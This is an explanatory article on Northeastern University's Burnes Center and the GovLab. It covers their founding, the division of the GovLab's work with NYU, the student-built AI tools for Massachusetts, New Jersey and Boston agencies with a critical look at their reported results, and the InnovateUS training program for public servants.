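# The Burnes Center for Social Change and the GovLab at Northeastern University

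## How the Burnes Center was founded and the GovLab came to span two universities

The Burnes Center for Social Change is part of Northeastern University in Boston. It gives public servants free training in AI and digital skills, builds AI tools for government agencies with student teams, and runs projects on schools, work and health. Its director is Beth Simone Noveck, a professor with appointments in law, engineering and public policy. Noveck also directs the Governance Lab, or GovLab, a research group that she and Stefaan Verhulst founded at New York University (NYU) in 2012. The Burnes Center calls the GovLab its "partner project". Verhulst is still at NYU, which lists him as an officer of the GovLab, so the GovLab name now covers work at both universities.

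### Noveck's career and the GovLab at NYU

Noveck designed software for public participation before she held public office. Her early projects, according to Northeastern University's *Beth Simone Noveck*, included Unchat, one of the first platforms for online deliberation, and Peer-to-Patent, which connected outside experts with policymakers. She was US deputy chief technology officer and ran the White House Open Government Initiative from 2009 to 2011, the dates given in the World Economic Forum's *Beth Simone Noveck*. The initiative aimed to make federal agencies more transparent and more open to outside help, and it led to data.gov, the federal site for public data sets. She later advised the British prime minister's office and sat on German Chancellor Angela Merkel's Digital Council.

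Her longest public job was in New Jersey, where Governor Phil Murphy named her the state's first chief innovation officer on August 13, 2018. NYU Tandon (2018), the university's engineering school, described the post as an addition to her work there as professor and GovLab director. In his January 2024 State of the State address, Murphy also made her the state's first chief AI strategist. Dave Cole took over the innovation post at the end of that month (State of New Jersey, *Governor Murphy Announces Dave Cole as New Jersey State Chief Innovation Officer*, 2024).

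Neither the state nor Noveck seems to have announced when her AI post ended. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still described her as chief AI strategist on January 6, 2026, two weeks before Murphy left office. The GovLab's *Beth Simone Noveck*, a biography with a list of events running to September 2026, describes the post in the past tense. The most likely end point is the change of governor.

For several years, New Jersey was both Noveck's employer and a partner of her center. In fall 2025, students in the center's AI for Impact program were building products with the state, according to the Burnes Center's *Impact Insider* (2025). These ties affect how much weight to give a New Jersey official's praise for the center.

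The GovLab was founded between its founder's work at the White House and in New Jersey. Its announcement, *New Research Network to Study and Design Innovative Ways of Solving Public*, gives the founding year as 2012. Woods (2018), in *Power Moves*, a column on new hires, gives 2014, perhaps because the MacArthur Foundation began supporting the group's best-funded early project that year. The earlier date is more reliable because it comes from the GovLab itself.

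That project was the Research Network on Opening Governance. The GovLab organized it with a three-year, $5 million grant and a gift from Google.org, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Research Network on Opening Governance*. Its members studied what happens when governments draw on a wider range of expertise and let outsiders take part in their decisions.

Under Noveck, the GovLab tried to put the same idea into practice in much of its other work. Through CrowdLaw, it studied and promoted public participation in lawmaking. Through Smarter Crowdsourcing, it gathered proposals on defined problems and turned them into handbooks for governments, including ones on corruption (2018) and COVID-19 (2020), both with the Inter-American Development Bank. Verhulst, meanwhile, built up a program on data reuse.

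### The move to Northeastern and the Burnes gift

Noveck moved to Northeastern before the center opened to the public. In the fall of 2020, invitations to her events still came from "The GovLab at NYU Tandon". Northeastern University's *Noveck Named to Apolitical's 100 Most Influential Academics in Government List*, a law school notice about a list released on December 17, 2021, introduces her as director of a Northeastern center. She therefore moved at some point in the roughly fourteen months between those invitations and the list. Neither university seems to have announced the appointment at the time, so a more exact date would be a guess.

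In that notice, the center's name is the Burnes Family Center for Social Change and Innovation. In *Beth Noveck*, a biography from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), it is the Burnes Family Center for Global Impact. Northeastern evidently settled on a name some months after it had a director, a donor and a working title.

Northeastern University publicly launched the Burnes Center on April 14, 2022. In *Northeastern launches the Burnes Center for Social Change*, it announced a $20 million gift from Nonnie Burnes, her husband Richard and their three children. Nonnie Burnes had been a Massachusetts Superior Court judge, the state's insurance commissioner, and a graduate and trustee of Northeastern. Richard Burnes was a founder of the venture capital firm Charles River Ventures. Richard said the idea came from a conversation between his wife and Northeastern's president,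 Joseph Aoun, about how best to bring about change. It became her main concern after she was diagnosed with kidney cancer, and she died in August 2021, aged 79, before the launch. The announcement gives no payment schedule and no split between endowment and spending, so the $20 million should not be read as a yearly budget.

The center's stated purpose was to develop people who could take on "climate change, racial justice, urban education reform" and other hard public problems. It was meant to train people more than to conduct research. Noveck's premise was that social innovation is a learnable skill, and the center would give activists, officials and students the mentors, resources and practical methods to turn an idea into a working project. She brought part of this approach from the GovLab. When the MacArthur network began, the foundation's president, Robert Gallucci, said that today's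 challenges could not be solved with yesterday's tools. The Burnes Center lists almost the same sentence among the beliefs on its home page.

Schools were the most personal part of the plan. Richard Burnes recalled that his wife, as a judge, had met bright children in court whom no one had taught to read properly. He also said of the center, "I want to see it fail in some things," because he believed that if none of its experiments failed, it was not reaching far enough.

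The interest in reading has lasted. In its fall 2025 report, the center described a pilot in East Boston in which twelve teachers took an 80-hour course in structured literacy, followed by a year of coaching. Structured literacy teaches reading through explicit work on sounds and spelling. The teachers rated their knowledge and confidence higher afterward, but results for the 27 students were not yet available. The center acknowledged that it had too few coaches per teacher to extend the model to Boston's 80 elementary schools. Richard Burnes's test would need the center to publish this kind of result, though it is not quite the failure he asked for.

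### When AI became central

The launch announcement does not mention AI. It mentions technology and data in one sentence, as something for community groups to work with. The ANZSOG biography already listed Noveck as core faculty at Northeastern's Institute for Experiential AI, but nobody presented AI as the reason for the center.

The change followed the arrival of generative AI, software that learns patterns from large amounts of existing material and uses them to produce text, images or code on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known example, in November 2022, seven months after the launch. The run of titles about AI in Noveck's Northeastern publication list begins in 2023.

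*The Burnes Center Quarterly Report*, dated July 2023, opens by listing five fields: democracy and governance, climate, education, labor and economic justice, and health. AI is not on the list, but many of the projects the report describes involve it. In May, InnovateUS, the center's training program for public servants, released a thirteen-minute tutorial on generative AI, and in June it released a report on how governments buy AI. The center was also working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that designs ways of consulting the public about technology, to collect people's views on AI for companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. A lecture series on democracy "in the age of AI" was due to start in September.

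Six months later the five fields had not changed, but AI had become a separate line of work. Northeastern students took a course called AI for Impact in fall 2023. On January 8, 2024, twelve of them began a co-op of the same name, according to the Burnes Center for Social Change's *Impact Insider* (2024). A co-op is a term of full-time work under Northeastern's system of alternating study and employment. The center was also bringing AI into its older areas of interest. For instance, a new project on children's reading explored how AI might help.

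By fall 2025, the opening statement referred to "new technology" instead of the five fields. Much of the report covered AI courses, student-built AI tools, the Reboot Democracy blog, and a meeting the center had organized at Princeton that June, attended by AI officials from 35 states. On the home page in November 2026, six of the twelve listed projects had AI in the title or one-line description, while none was about climate change and none mentioned racial justice.

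Some of this work is new, but some may be existing work under a new label. The January 2024 report described A Healthier Democracy, a partner program led by the emergency physician Alister Martin, as an organizing effort that used hospitals and clinics to register voters and sign patients up for benefits. By November 2026 its one-line description was "Leveraging AI to drive civic engagement and economic opportunity." That line alone doesn't show how much the work had changed. The center's broader turn to AI began in the spring of 2023, and by January 2024 most of its work involved AI.

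### The division with NYU: staff

Northeastern and NYU do not appear to have published any agreement about the GovLab. NYU seems to have issued no statement when Noveck left, and Verhulst seems to have published no account of how the two founders divided the work. The closest thing to an outside statement comes from the Luce Foundation, a funder of both bodies, which wrote in a grant note that the Burnes Center "is now home to GovLab". The note, which is about an online course for government workers, gets Noveck's surname wrong and doesn't mention Verhulst or NYU, so it is weak evidence that the whole GovLab moved.

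The division below is therefore an inference from biographies and project pages. These are good evidence of the titles people use and the work they put their names to, but poor evidence of who pays their salaries or has the final say over a project.

Verhulst is the clearest example of someone on the NYU side of the GovLab. NYU Tandon's *Stefaan Verhulst* lists him as a research professor at the university's Center for Urban Science and Progress and as co-founder and chief research and development officer of the GovLab. He has a second base in Brussels, where he co-founded The DataTank, a group that works on reusing data for the common good, and is its principal scientific advisor. He also edits the journal *Data & Policy*. The GovLab's *Stefaan Verhulst*, a longer biography on its website, gives the same two bases and lists the GovLab as "New York". Neither biography mentions Northeastern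 or the Burnes Center.

The September 2026 version of The GovLab's *Team* lists Adam Zable, Hannah Chafetz, Nadiya Safonova and Andrew Zahuranec as research fellows at the GovLab, with no Burnes title. All four work on data. Zable works on rules and tools for reusing it responsibly, Chafetz works on data and health, and Safonova belongs to the GovLab's Data Program. None of their entries names a university as employer, and Zable lives in Germany. The reasons for placing them on the NYU side are their subject and their connection to Verhulst, who directed the Data Program.

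Others work for both organizations. Anirudh Dinesh is chief technology officer of the Burnes Center and the GovLab. Dane Gambrell, an NYU graduate, is a research fellow at the GovLab and a research scientist at the Burnes Center, where he studies how AI is changing work and government. Stephan Schmidt, an AI producer, is on a development team that serves both. All three work in Noveck's area, on AI tools, digital infrastructure or research for public institutions.

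The April 2026 version of The GovLab's *Team* listed Dinesh and Gambrell only as GovLab research fellows, so their double titles may be recent, or the GovLab may have been slow to record them. The same version listed Verhulst as chief of research and development and director of the Data Program. By September, his entry described him as co-founder of "several research organizations", including the GovLab "at New York University", with unspecified leadership positions. The new biography is only weak evidence of a parting of ways, and NYU still listed him in his old role.

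Counting the names under each university on the team page would not give the size of either group, because the page mixes current staff with people who have left or are on leave. It lists Dino Cantú-Pedraza as a former senior fellow, and Victoria Alsina as a senior fellow on leave to be a minister in the government of Catalonia. Some entries are also years old. The entry for the journalist Caleb Gayle, still up in September 2026, lists a book as due in June 2022 and gives Gayle's affiliation as the "Burnes Family Center for Global Impact", a name the center had dropped by its launch.

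### Projects

The projects are split more sharply than the staff. Verhulst's side works mainly on data collaboratives and data stewardship. In a data collaborative, organizations, often private companies, give others access to their data for a public purpose. For example, a phone company might let researchers use records of how people move around a city. A data steward is the person inside an organization whose job is to find such uses and make sure they are responsible. The GovLab's *Data Stewards* argues that combining previously separate data sets can produce a great deal of value but also brings risks, above all to privacy, so someone has to weigh the two. The paper describes the GovLab as a research center at NYU's engineering school, as Verhulst did when testifying at a New York City hearing on data sharing.

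Noveck's side consists of InnovateUS and its research arm, the Observatory of Public Sector AI; AI for Impact; and Reboot Democracy. Her biography on the GovLab site lists these as her current projects. The twelve entries listed on the Burnes Center's home page also include InnovateUS, AI for Impact and Reboot Democracy, but not data collaboratives or data stewardship.

Verhulst's group studies who may use which data and on what terms, while Noveck's studies how officials and citizens can use new technology. AI does not separate the two groups, since biographies of Verhulst also mention it and Zable's work includes AI governance.

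The two lines of work had probably begun to separate well before anyone changed universities. The selected publications attached to the Burnes Center for Social Change's *Beth Simone Noveck* run to August 2022, and the latest one she shares with Verhulst is a February 2017 report on data analysis in Britain's National Health Service. After that, her co-authors are mostly people from the participation and training projects, including Dinesh and Gambrell. A selected list can omit work, but this one is consistent with Noveck's move having separated two programs that already ran side by side, rather than splitting a single program.

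### Name and website

Although the GovLab's work has divided, both founders still present the GovLab as theirs, and both have biographies on its website. The Burnes Center's term for the relationship, "partner project", was in use by December 2021, before the public launch. The term is loose, since "partner" suggests two equal bodies and "project" suggests that one belongs to the other. The usual wording, "its partner project", favors the second reading, but no document supports it.

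Outside sources tend to place the GovLab at whichever university employs the person they are writing about. The trade magazine Government Technology's *New Jersey Appoints Beth Noveck as First Chief AI Strategist* puts both of her organizations at Northeastern. An item in the *Boston Globe*, excerpted by Northeastern University, refers to "the Governance Lab at Northeastern University". An older headline in the World Economic Forum's *Beth Simone Noveck* lists Northeastern, the Burnes Center, the GovLab and NYU together.

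The GovLab's own site is no more consistent. Its entry for José Luis Martí, a legal philosopher in Barcelona, still lists him as working with "the Governance Lab at New York University" on CrowdLaw, although CrowdLaw was Noveck's subject and she has since left NYU. Another entry describes InnovateUS as a joint project of the Burnes Center and the GovLab. The Burnes Center's home page omits the GovLab from its list of twelve projects.

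## AI tools built for government agencies and what the case reports show

Student teams in AI for Impact build tools for state agencies, cities and civic groups, and the Burnes Center publishes short accounts of the projects. Most of these accounts are case reports, in which the people who built or used a tool describe what it did, with no comparison group. Such reports are good evidence of how a tool works and who tried it, but weak evidence of time or money saved unless they also give the number of cases, the baseline, the errors and who did the measuring. Only one of the program's projects comes close to reporting all four.

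### How the program works

Governor Maura Healey announced the program's partnership with Massachusetts, called InnovateMA, in February 2024. According to the Burnes Center for Social Change's *InnovateMA*, the first twelve co-op students spent six months with five state bodies: the Boston-area transit authority (MBTA), the public health insurance program MassHealth, the Department of Transportation (MassDOT), the technology office, and the energy and environment office.

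The Burnes Center for Social Change describes how its projects work in *What We've Built* (2026), a portfolio of the tools. Teams first define the problem by studying how agency staff work, finding the bottlenecks and agreeing on what success would look like. They then build in the client's own cloud account, the rented computing space where the agency already runs its systems, so students can test with real users early, without a long procurement. At the end of a short cycle, the agency should have a working tool and its documentation.

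Work on the MBTA's paratransit service, which carries people with disabilities, shows why it is important to understand the problem before choosing a tool. Students started on a higher-tech way to book rides but changed course after hearing that most riders prefer to phone, according to Axios' *Healey admin's AI blueprint for Massachusetts starts to take shape* (2024). They delivered a chatbot for the staff who answer the public's questions. Staff were using it by June 2024, and one of the students who built it told Northeastern Global News (2024) that many staff called it their fastest way to find information.

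Handover can take longer than the center's description suggests. HEKA, the assistant for highway engineers, went live six months after its builder's student term ended, and only because MassDOT hired the builder to continue. In a state procurement notice on BidNet Direct, an unnamed contractor offers to finish developing an AI agent for the Massachusetts health agency's IT staff, fix its defects and make it "production ready". The agent is apparently the program's IT Ops Genie. A student term may therefore produce a prototype that the agency has to pay someone to complete.

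The program has grown quickly, from more than 50 students by fall 2025 to 92 in the late-2026 version of the Burnes Center for Social Change's *The AI for Impact Program*. That version and the February 2026 portfolio both give a total of 26 tools, but each lists 27. Twelve are for Massachusetts state bodies, four for Boston, three for New Jersey, five for civic groups and their partners, and three for InnovateUS, the center's own training program. The total did not change between February and late 2026, so the later list may not include the center's newest work.

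The center also reports that eight of the first twelve students later took jobs in Massachusetts government, though "jobs" may overstate it. The Burnes Center for Social Change's *GENIE*, an account of a secure space where state employees can try AI, says that the state technology office hired eight co-op students "as interns", who may or may not be the same eight. MassDOT took on both HEKA students as contractors, and one of them, Sai Panindra Santosh Kumar Majji, had moved to a government technology company by July 2025. The program brings students into public work, but the center has not reported how many stay.

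### HEKA: from a question to an answer

HEKA stands for Highway Engineer Knowledge Agent. New highway engineers have to learn many manuals, standard procedures and directives, and a wave of retirements has left fewer senior colleagues to ask. Majji built a prototype with ChatGPT from a few scanned documents, then revised it using engineers' comments (Northeastern Global News, *AI assistant built by Northeastern grad helps MassDOT engineers work faster*, 2025).

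In a podcast interview, Jason Snyder, the state's technology secretary, said that if an engineer types that they want to build a bridge, for example, HEKA returns a list of the policies that apply, with links to the documents. The center says the answers draw on standards MassDOT has approved. Jonathan Gulliver, the state highway administrator, listed the source material as procedures, engineering directives and permit documents (Gulliver (2025), in *A National Discussion on Artificial Intelligence*).

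The center and MassDOT have said less about how HEKA produces its answers. Such assistants usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant text before a language model writes anything. The Burnes Center for Social Change confirms in *IT Ops Genie* that a sister tool uses this method, and HEKA's links to sources suggest that it works in much the same way.

In a typical system, the developers first cut the manuals into passages of a few paragraphs. A model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the engineer asks about a bridge, the software converts the question too and finds the closest passages. A common measure of closeness treats the two lists as arrows in space and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is near 1 when the arrows point in nearly the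 same direction. The software then gives the language model the question, the closest few passages, and an instruction to answer only from those passages. Finally, it attaches links to the documents the passages came from.

The search can miss a relevant passage or return an outdated one, and the model can misstate a passage that the search found correctly. Links help the engineer catch misstatements by comparing the answer with the source, but they help much less with omissions, because an engineer who receives nine of the ten rules that apply has no link to the tenth.

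Developers can test for both kinds of error. Gadiraju, Liao and colleagues (2024) built a similar assistant covering 41 bridge technologies and reported about 95% accuracy on questions in its field. *Developing an AI Assistant for Knowledge Management and Workforce Training*, a paper on tools for state transportation departments, proposes a separate software agent to evaluate answers. Neither the center nor MassDOT appears to have published an error rate for HEKA.

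The Burnes Center for Social Change's *HEKA* reports a 78% time saving over manual search in "early testing". Majji gave the same figure to Northeastern Global News, and Gulliver put it on a conference slide. None of these three sources gave the number of engineers, the questions they looked up, how long a manual search took or who measured the times. Amazon Web Services also put the 78% in the title of a December 2025 case study, which the center lists in the Burnes Center for Social Change's *AI4Impact News*. Amazon Web Services is one of the state's technology partners, so its case study is a supplier's account of a customer. All of these reports probably rely on a single early test.

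Northeastern Global News reported that engineers worked "78% faster", while the center and Gulliver described a 78% saving in time. If a manual search takes an hour, a 78% saving cuts it to 13 minutes, but working 78% faster cuts it only to 34. The testers more likely meant the center's version. The saving applies only to searching, not to design work as a whole, so a 78% saving would free about 16% of the week for an engineer who spends a fifth of it looking things up.

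### One L and ABE: contract review and buying advice

One L has the best evidence of any tool in the portfolio. Companies bidding for Massachusetts contracts often ask to change the state's standard terms, and lawyers at the Operational Services Division (OSD), the state's purchasing agency, have to find every conflict. One L does the first review. It flags conflicting or ambiguous language, drafts a marked-up version and notes which section of the state's terms applies to each change.

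In an award application published in the National Association of State Procurement Officials' *2025 Cronin Submission Booklet* (2025), OSD described a six-week pilot of One L on 20 vendor submissions. The tool flagged 93% of the terms that the lawyers eventually identified, and average review time fell from about six hours to under one. The review times came from OSD's internal logs, and its attorneys checked the tool's reports. The application reports a sample size, a baseline, a partial error rate and who did the measuring, which is more than is available for any other tool in the portfolio.

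The widely cited 83% reduction only restates those two times, since a cut from six hours to one is five-sixths, or about 83%. OSD gives the figure as 83.33%, but the extra digits don't make it more precise because both times are rounded.

The 93% figure means that One L missed 7% of the terms that mattered to the lawyers. OSD did not report how many harmless terms the tool flagged, or whether the lawyers made their own lists before they saw the tool's. If they worked from its report, they may have overlooked some of the terms it missed, and the true miss rate would then be higher.

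A lawyer who must not miss a term still has to read the document, which typically runs to 40 pages. OSD's application does not make clear whether the remaining hour of review includes a full reading. OSD's lawyers negotiated 62 such documents in fiscal year 2024, and at five hours saved on each, OSD calculated a saving of 310 hours, worth about $31,000. If the hour does not include a full reading, and one takes two more hours, the review takes three hours instead of six. The saving is then 50%, or 186 hours in total, which is still useful. A second pilot could show which estimate is closer.

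ABE, the Assistive Buyer Engine, answers state buyers' questions about purchasing rules. At first it could tell buyers whether they had to buy a pencil through a statewide contract, but not whether any such contract offered pencils. Buyers often needed the second answer, so the team added the contract index in response to early testers.

All of ABE's performance figures in the award application are forecasts. OSD expected ABE to receive 3,000 questions in the first three months, answer 85% of them without a human expert, and save 300 staff hours. That saving is less than half of what OSD's other figures imply, since at its estimate of 15 minutes per question, 85% of 3,000 questions would take staff about 638 hours. OSD may have discounted the total to be cautious, but it did not explain how. The forecast also assumes that ABE would receive about 1,000 questions a month, as many as all the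 calls and emails OSD currently gets.

Better evidence should be easy to collect. The Burnes Center for Social Change's *Assistive Buyers Engine* describes a built-in dashboard where administrators can upload test questions and score ABE's answers. The center does not seem to have published any scores from it.

### FAIR: summaries of civil rights interviews

FAIR is a tool for New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights, which investigates discrimination complaints. The division's caseload rose from 393 complaints in 2020 to more than 1,000 in 2023. FAIR transcribes recorded interviews, drafts a summary in the division's preferred format and lets investigators ask questions about what a witness said.

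The students interviewed eleven people at the division and chose to focus on interview summaries because they caused the most delay. They had originally planned to generate several kinds of legal document, but the Burnes Center for Social Change's *FAIR* reports that this did not work because it put the integrity of the legal process at risk. This is one of the few failures the program has described publicly, and narrowing the tool was probably the right decision.

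The center's headline claim is that FAIR cuts a job of up to two hours to under a minute. Elsewhere, the same account gives the new time as ">5 minutes", perhaps a slip for less than five. The shorter time may cover only the software producing a draft, while the longer one may also include a quick look by the investigator.

Neither allows for a thorough check. One tester estimated that a careful summary takes about twice as long as the interview, or two hours for a one-hour interview. Checking the draft against the full recording would take at least another hour. FAIR marks when events occur in the recording so that an investigator can jump to the relevant passages, but this only helps check statements that were included in the draft. The center reports that FAIR's transcripts were 36% more accurate than those from Microsoft Teams, but it doesn't give either error rate or the number of recordings.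 It also gives no error rate for the summaries, where an omission could affect someone's case.

### A-IEP and Link Health: help for families and patients

A-IEP, built with the group Innovate Public Schools, translates and summarizes Individualized Education Programs for parents of children in special education. These documents set out the services a school must provide to each child. Parents helped design the tool, and 150 caregivers tried it before its public release in February 2026. The center reports that families get a translated summary in minutes, where they used to wait weeks or months for a translated document.

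The difference in waiting time is large enough to be convincing without a formal trial, although a summary contains less than a full translation. The evidence for accuracy is weaker, because the center reports that survey respondents had high confidence in the tool and unanimously wanted it to expand, but doesn't say how many people responded. Parents who need a translation would also have trouble noticing a mistake in it. If the tool changed 30 minutes of speech therapy a day to 30 minutes a week, a parent might be just as confident in it. A better test would be to have a bilingual specialist compare a sample of summaries with the originals.

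The Link Health tool screens patients for public benefits while they wait for medical care. The center credits it with helping to secure more than $5 million in federal benefits, and reports over 100 active users. In a survey, staff who help patients apply estimated that they save 1.5 to 2 hours a shift.

The $5 million shows the scale of the work but not how much the software added, since some of these patients would have applied on paper or through a staff member without it. To measure the software's contribution, Link Health would need to compare enrollment with and without it, for instance at clinics that adopted it at different times. Link Health also has a connection to the center through Alister Martin of A Healthier Democracy, who is on the center's faculty and writes and speaks about Link Health's work.

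### Figures that describe the client, and tools no longer in use

Some "impact" entries in the portfolio describe the client instead of the tool. For MassHealth Helper, which helps enrollment staff with eligibility rules, the center notes that MassHealth covers more than a quarter of the state's residents, but this figure does not measure use of the tool.

The largest claim is for Launchpad, which searches Boston's public data. The center credits it with saving residents more than 1.4 million hours, about two hours for every person in the city, but doesn't show how it calculated this. It is hard to see how a search tool could have saved that much time, and without an explanation the figure is not useful evidence.

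The center introduces the whole portfolio as products "in use". The latest reports on individual tools are more mixed.

| Tool | Client | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| HEKA | MassDOT | Live since November 2024; wider adoption under consideration in 2025 |
| Paratransit assistant | MBTA | In use by customer service staff in June 2024 |
| Grants Navigator | Massachusetts energy and environment office | On the state website, covering 85 grant programs |
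| GrantWell, which helps towns apply for grants | Massachusetts administration and finance office | State launch in March 2026, after a pilot |
| A-IEP | Innovate Public Schools | Public release in February 2026 |
| Link Health tool | Link Health | In regular use in February 2026 |
| One L | OSD | Past its first pilot; still in development in January 2026 |
| ABE | OSD | In testing by OSD staff in January 2026 |
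| FAIR | New Jersey Division on Civil Rights | In testing after the spring 2025 project |
| Permit search | City of Boston | Public trial version |
| Civic Connect | POPVOX Foundation | Pilot that led to a different product |
| AC Helper | Fair Count | Lapsed |

AC Helper guided families through enrollment in the Affordable Connectivity Program, a federal subsidy for internet bills. The subsidy ran out of money and ended in June 2024, but the February 2026 portfolio still describes the tool in the present tense. The center says AC Helper informed its later benefits tools.

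Accounts of ABE's status conflict. The center describes it both as in testing and as "deployed into production", and an award application from the Massachusetts Operational Services Division (OSD) describes it as available to 64 agencies. In January 2026, OSD wrote in *OSD's Process Innovations Earn National Recognition* that its own staff were still testing ABE and that it looked forward to releasing it to other departments. That is the most reliable account, because it is dated and comes from the agency that would have to run the tool.

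### Awards, state review and overlapping roles

One L and ABE received their best-known outside endorsement when they won the 2025 George Cronin Gold Award, which NASPO gives for excellence in public procurement. The partnership behind them also won NASPO's Academic Collaboration Award. Procurement officials know the work well, so their approval is a good sign that the tools address a real problem. However, the Gold Award does not independently confirm the tools' results, because OSD submitted the application, the application's figures for ABE were predictions, and both tools were still in development or testing when they won.

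Massachusetts's AI Center of Excellence also reviews each university project for ethical use, privacy and compliance with state standards, and agencies get the tool only after the team has responded, according to the Massachusetts Executive Office of Technology Services and Security's *UMass Students Present AI Agency Projects to Governor Healey* (2025). The same office's *Commonwealth AI Center of Excellence* (2025) describes a risk group that assesses proposed uses of AI. These reviews are a safeguard against leaks of private data and careless deployment. Neither description mentions checking claims about time saved, and the office in charge is itself a client of AI for Impact.

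The overlap is closer in Boston, where Santiago Garces is both the city's chief information officer and AI for Impact's technical lead. He knows what the city needs and can get students access to staff and data, but when his office praises one of these tools, he is also assessing a program he helps run. For the permit search, the team used 25 years of records to sort applications into 260 paths based on what residents want to do. As Garces told Rojas in *AI Beta Looks To Simplify Boston Permitting Process*, "People are trying to redo their bathroom, they want to build a restaurant."

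When students built FAIR in the spring of 2025, Noveck was both director of the Burnes Center and New Jersey's chief AI strategist. The project's partners included the state's Office of Innovation, which she had previously led. There is no published evidence that Noveck chose the project or influenced the division's opinion of it, and the favorable comments came from staff who had tested the tool. Still, an evaluation of FAIR would be more credible from someone who worked for neither the center nor the state.

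## Training public servants in AI and what the data can show

InnovateUS, the Burnes Center's free training program, reaches far more people than the student-built tools do. It also collects far more data, with more than 100,000 survey responses from learners before and after courses. But the surveys record how learners feel about AI and how they plan to use it, so they cannot show whether public services have improved.

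### The program and its courses

Noveck founded InnovateUS to teach digital skills in general, and New Jersey was a founding member. A coalition of public-sector training and innovation leaders governs the program. In *Google.org support to train more government workers in digital skills*, Noveck contrasted Singapore, which requires its officials to train in digital skills, with the United States, which does not. At the time, the program offered weekly workshops and a 15-part course on taking a project from idea to execution.

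Before writing an AI course, InnovateUS consulted more than 100 people between December 2023 and January 2024. *InnovateUS releases results of listening series on federal and state AI training* (Dorgelo and Valenta, 2024) describes three sessions with representatives of 11 states, 19 federal bodies, and 16 companies, universities and civic technology groups. Participants wanted a free, self-paced basic course for all staff, with quizzes and exercises linked to their daily work. They suggested practicing on public or made-up data to avoid pasting confidential records into a chatbot. One industry expert thought the training's success would depend on getting learners' "fingers on keyboard".

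The result was "Responsible AI for Public Professionals", which InnovateUS launched in July 2024 and now offers in two parts. According to InnovateUS's *District of Columbia AI Learning Hub*, the first part takes 35 minutes and covers practical uses of generative AI in government work, and the second takes 32 minutes and covers privacy, bias, copyright, deepfakes and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The free, self-paced format closely follows what participants asked for in the sessions, though practice is harder to fit into 67 minutes.

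Live workshops cover narrower subjects. In November 2026, for example, the head of California's Office of Data and Innovation was due to help teach a workshop on whether to buy or build AI tools, and a union president to help teach one on agreements with workers about AI. Earlier series covered policing, public communication and public participation, the last with Danielle Allen of Harvard.

The Burnes Center called its June 2025 meeting at Princeton the first national gathering of state AI leaders. Three of the country's largest cities and the Cherokee Nation also took part. The center said participants committed to designing AI tools in the public interest, but it did not list the commitments. Several states signed training agreements over the following year. Others, including Ohio and Pennsylvania, had signed them before the meeting, so its influence is hard to judge.

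### State and city agreements

Most of the program's growth has come through agreements with whole governments. InnovateUS's *Upskilling the Public Sector* lists announcements for Oregon and San Francisco in July 2025, and for Massachusetts, Georgia and Utah that November and December. Delaware, Alabama and the city of Alexandria followed between March and June 2026. According to the Georgia Technology Authority's *New AI training helps employees use technology with confidence and care* (2025), Georgia's agreement gives state employees access to the two-part course and supports existing state rules that require staff to label AI-generated content and check it for errors and bias.

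Washington, DC, went further in February 2026 by requiring the training for all employees and contractors, who have 90 days from notification to complete it. It is unclear whether the requirement covers both parts of the course. The DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer's announcement, *DC Becomes First Major U.S. City to Require Responsible AI Training* (2026), directs staff only to the first part, while GovTech's *Washington, D.C., Mandates AI Training for Staff, Contractors* describes the training as consisting of both. If only the first part is required, staff can skip the second, which covers privacy, bias and false answers.

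In fall 2025, New York began a pilot in which 1,200 employees took InnovateUS courses and used AI Pro, an assistant built on Google's Gemini model. This came closer to the practice that the listening sessions had recommended. According to GovTech's *After Pilot, NYS Expands Staff AI Training to Over 100,000*, 41% of participants had never used generative AI before. Afterward, 75% said AI Pro saved them time, and 90% said they understood AI better. The state then extended the program to more than 100,000 employees.

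The participants had both the course and the assistant, so the pilot cannot separate the effects of the two. They entered 170,000 prompts, about 140 each. That is better evidence of use than survey answers, though a few enthusiasts may have entered many of the prompts.

### How many people InnovateUS has trained

InnovateUS had trained over 40,000 learners in more than 100 agencies by October 2024, according to *InnovateUS expands free, online AI training for public sector with Google.org support* (Silverman, 2024). By summer 2025, the center put the number of public service professionals trained at over 100,000. The Observatory of Public Sector AI, which InnovateUS runs with the GovLab, held anonymized data from more than 150,000 public servants by April 2026, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Observatory of Public Sector AI*. Reboot Democracy's October 2026 post *From Curiosity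 to Capability* gives the latest total as more than 250,000.

The wording suggests that all four figures count people, but InnovateUS does not appear to have published a definition of "trained". So it is unclear whether a person who attends three workshops counts once or three times, or whether a person who enrolls in a course and leaves after five minutes counts at all. The 150,000 figure differs from the others because it counts people whose data the Observatory holds.

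The post's full title refers to training 250,000 public servants "on AI", but according to its text, the total includes courses and workshops on human-centered design and data analysis, so the number trained in AI is probably smaller. It is still large, with 32,981 people in Washington, DC, 29,000 in Indiana and 28,000 in Ohio, according to the post.

Survey counts give a rough idea of how many learners finish. Between June 2024 and May 2026, InnovateUS collected 106,300 responses before courses and 67,002 after them, or 63% as many (Blake, 2026, *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*). The true completion rate could be higher, because some people finish a course and skip the survey. The Observatory already had data on 150,000 people in April, well above the 106,300 responses, perhaps because the larger figure includes workshops or enrollment records.

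### What the Observatory has found

The Observatory hypothesizes that the right investments in public servants' skills can measurably improve how government performs and, in the end, what residents get from it. The GovLab's *Launching the Observatory of Public Sector AI* sets out a plan to test this. Researchers would first measure what learners know and which tasks they use AI for. They would then compare each learner's skill, confidence and ethical reasoning before and after training, and contact them again three to six months later. Eventually they would pair learners' own reports of better work with agencies' performance records.

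The GovLab planned a first report for spring 2026, and it came out in October. Gregory Porumbescu of Rutgers University, one of its authors, announced it with Lee Rainie of Elon University. The report appears to be the only one the Observatory has published, and it covers only the early steps of the plan.

Before their first course, 51% of respondents had never used generative AI, and another 14% had used it only outside work. *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use* (McCue, 2026) combines these groups as the "nearly two-thirds" without workplace experience. Of those who did not use AI at all, 28% said it did not apply to their role, 23% did not know how to use it, and 19% were unsure whether their employer allowed it.

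These answers can help an agency decide what to do next. A course can help someone who does not know how to use AI, but a one-page policy would do more for someone who does not know whether it is allowed. At its launch, the Observatory said organizational obstacles, such as unclear permission and limited access, shape adoption "far more than skill alone". The October figures don't support that very well, since more non-users lacked know-how than were unsure about permission.

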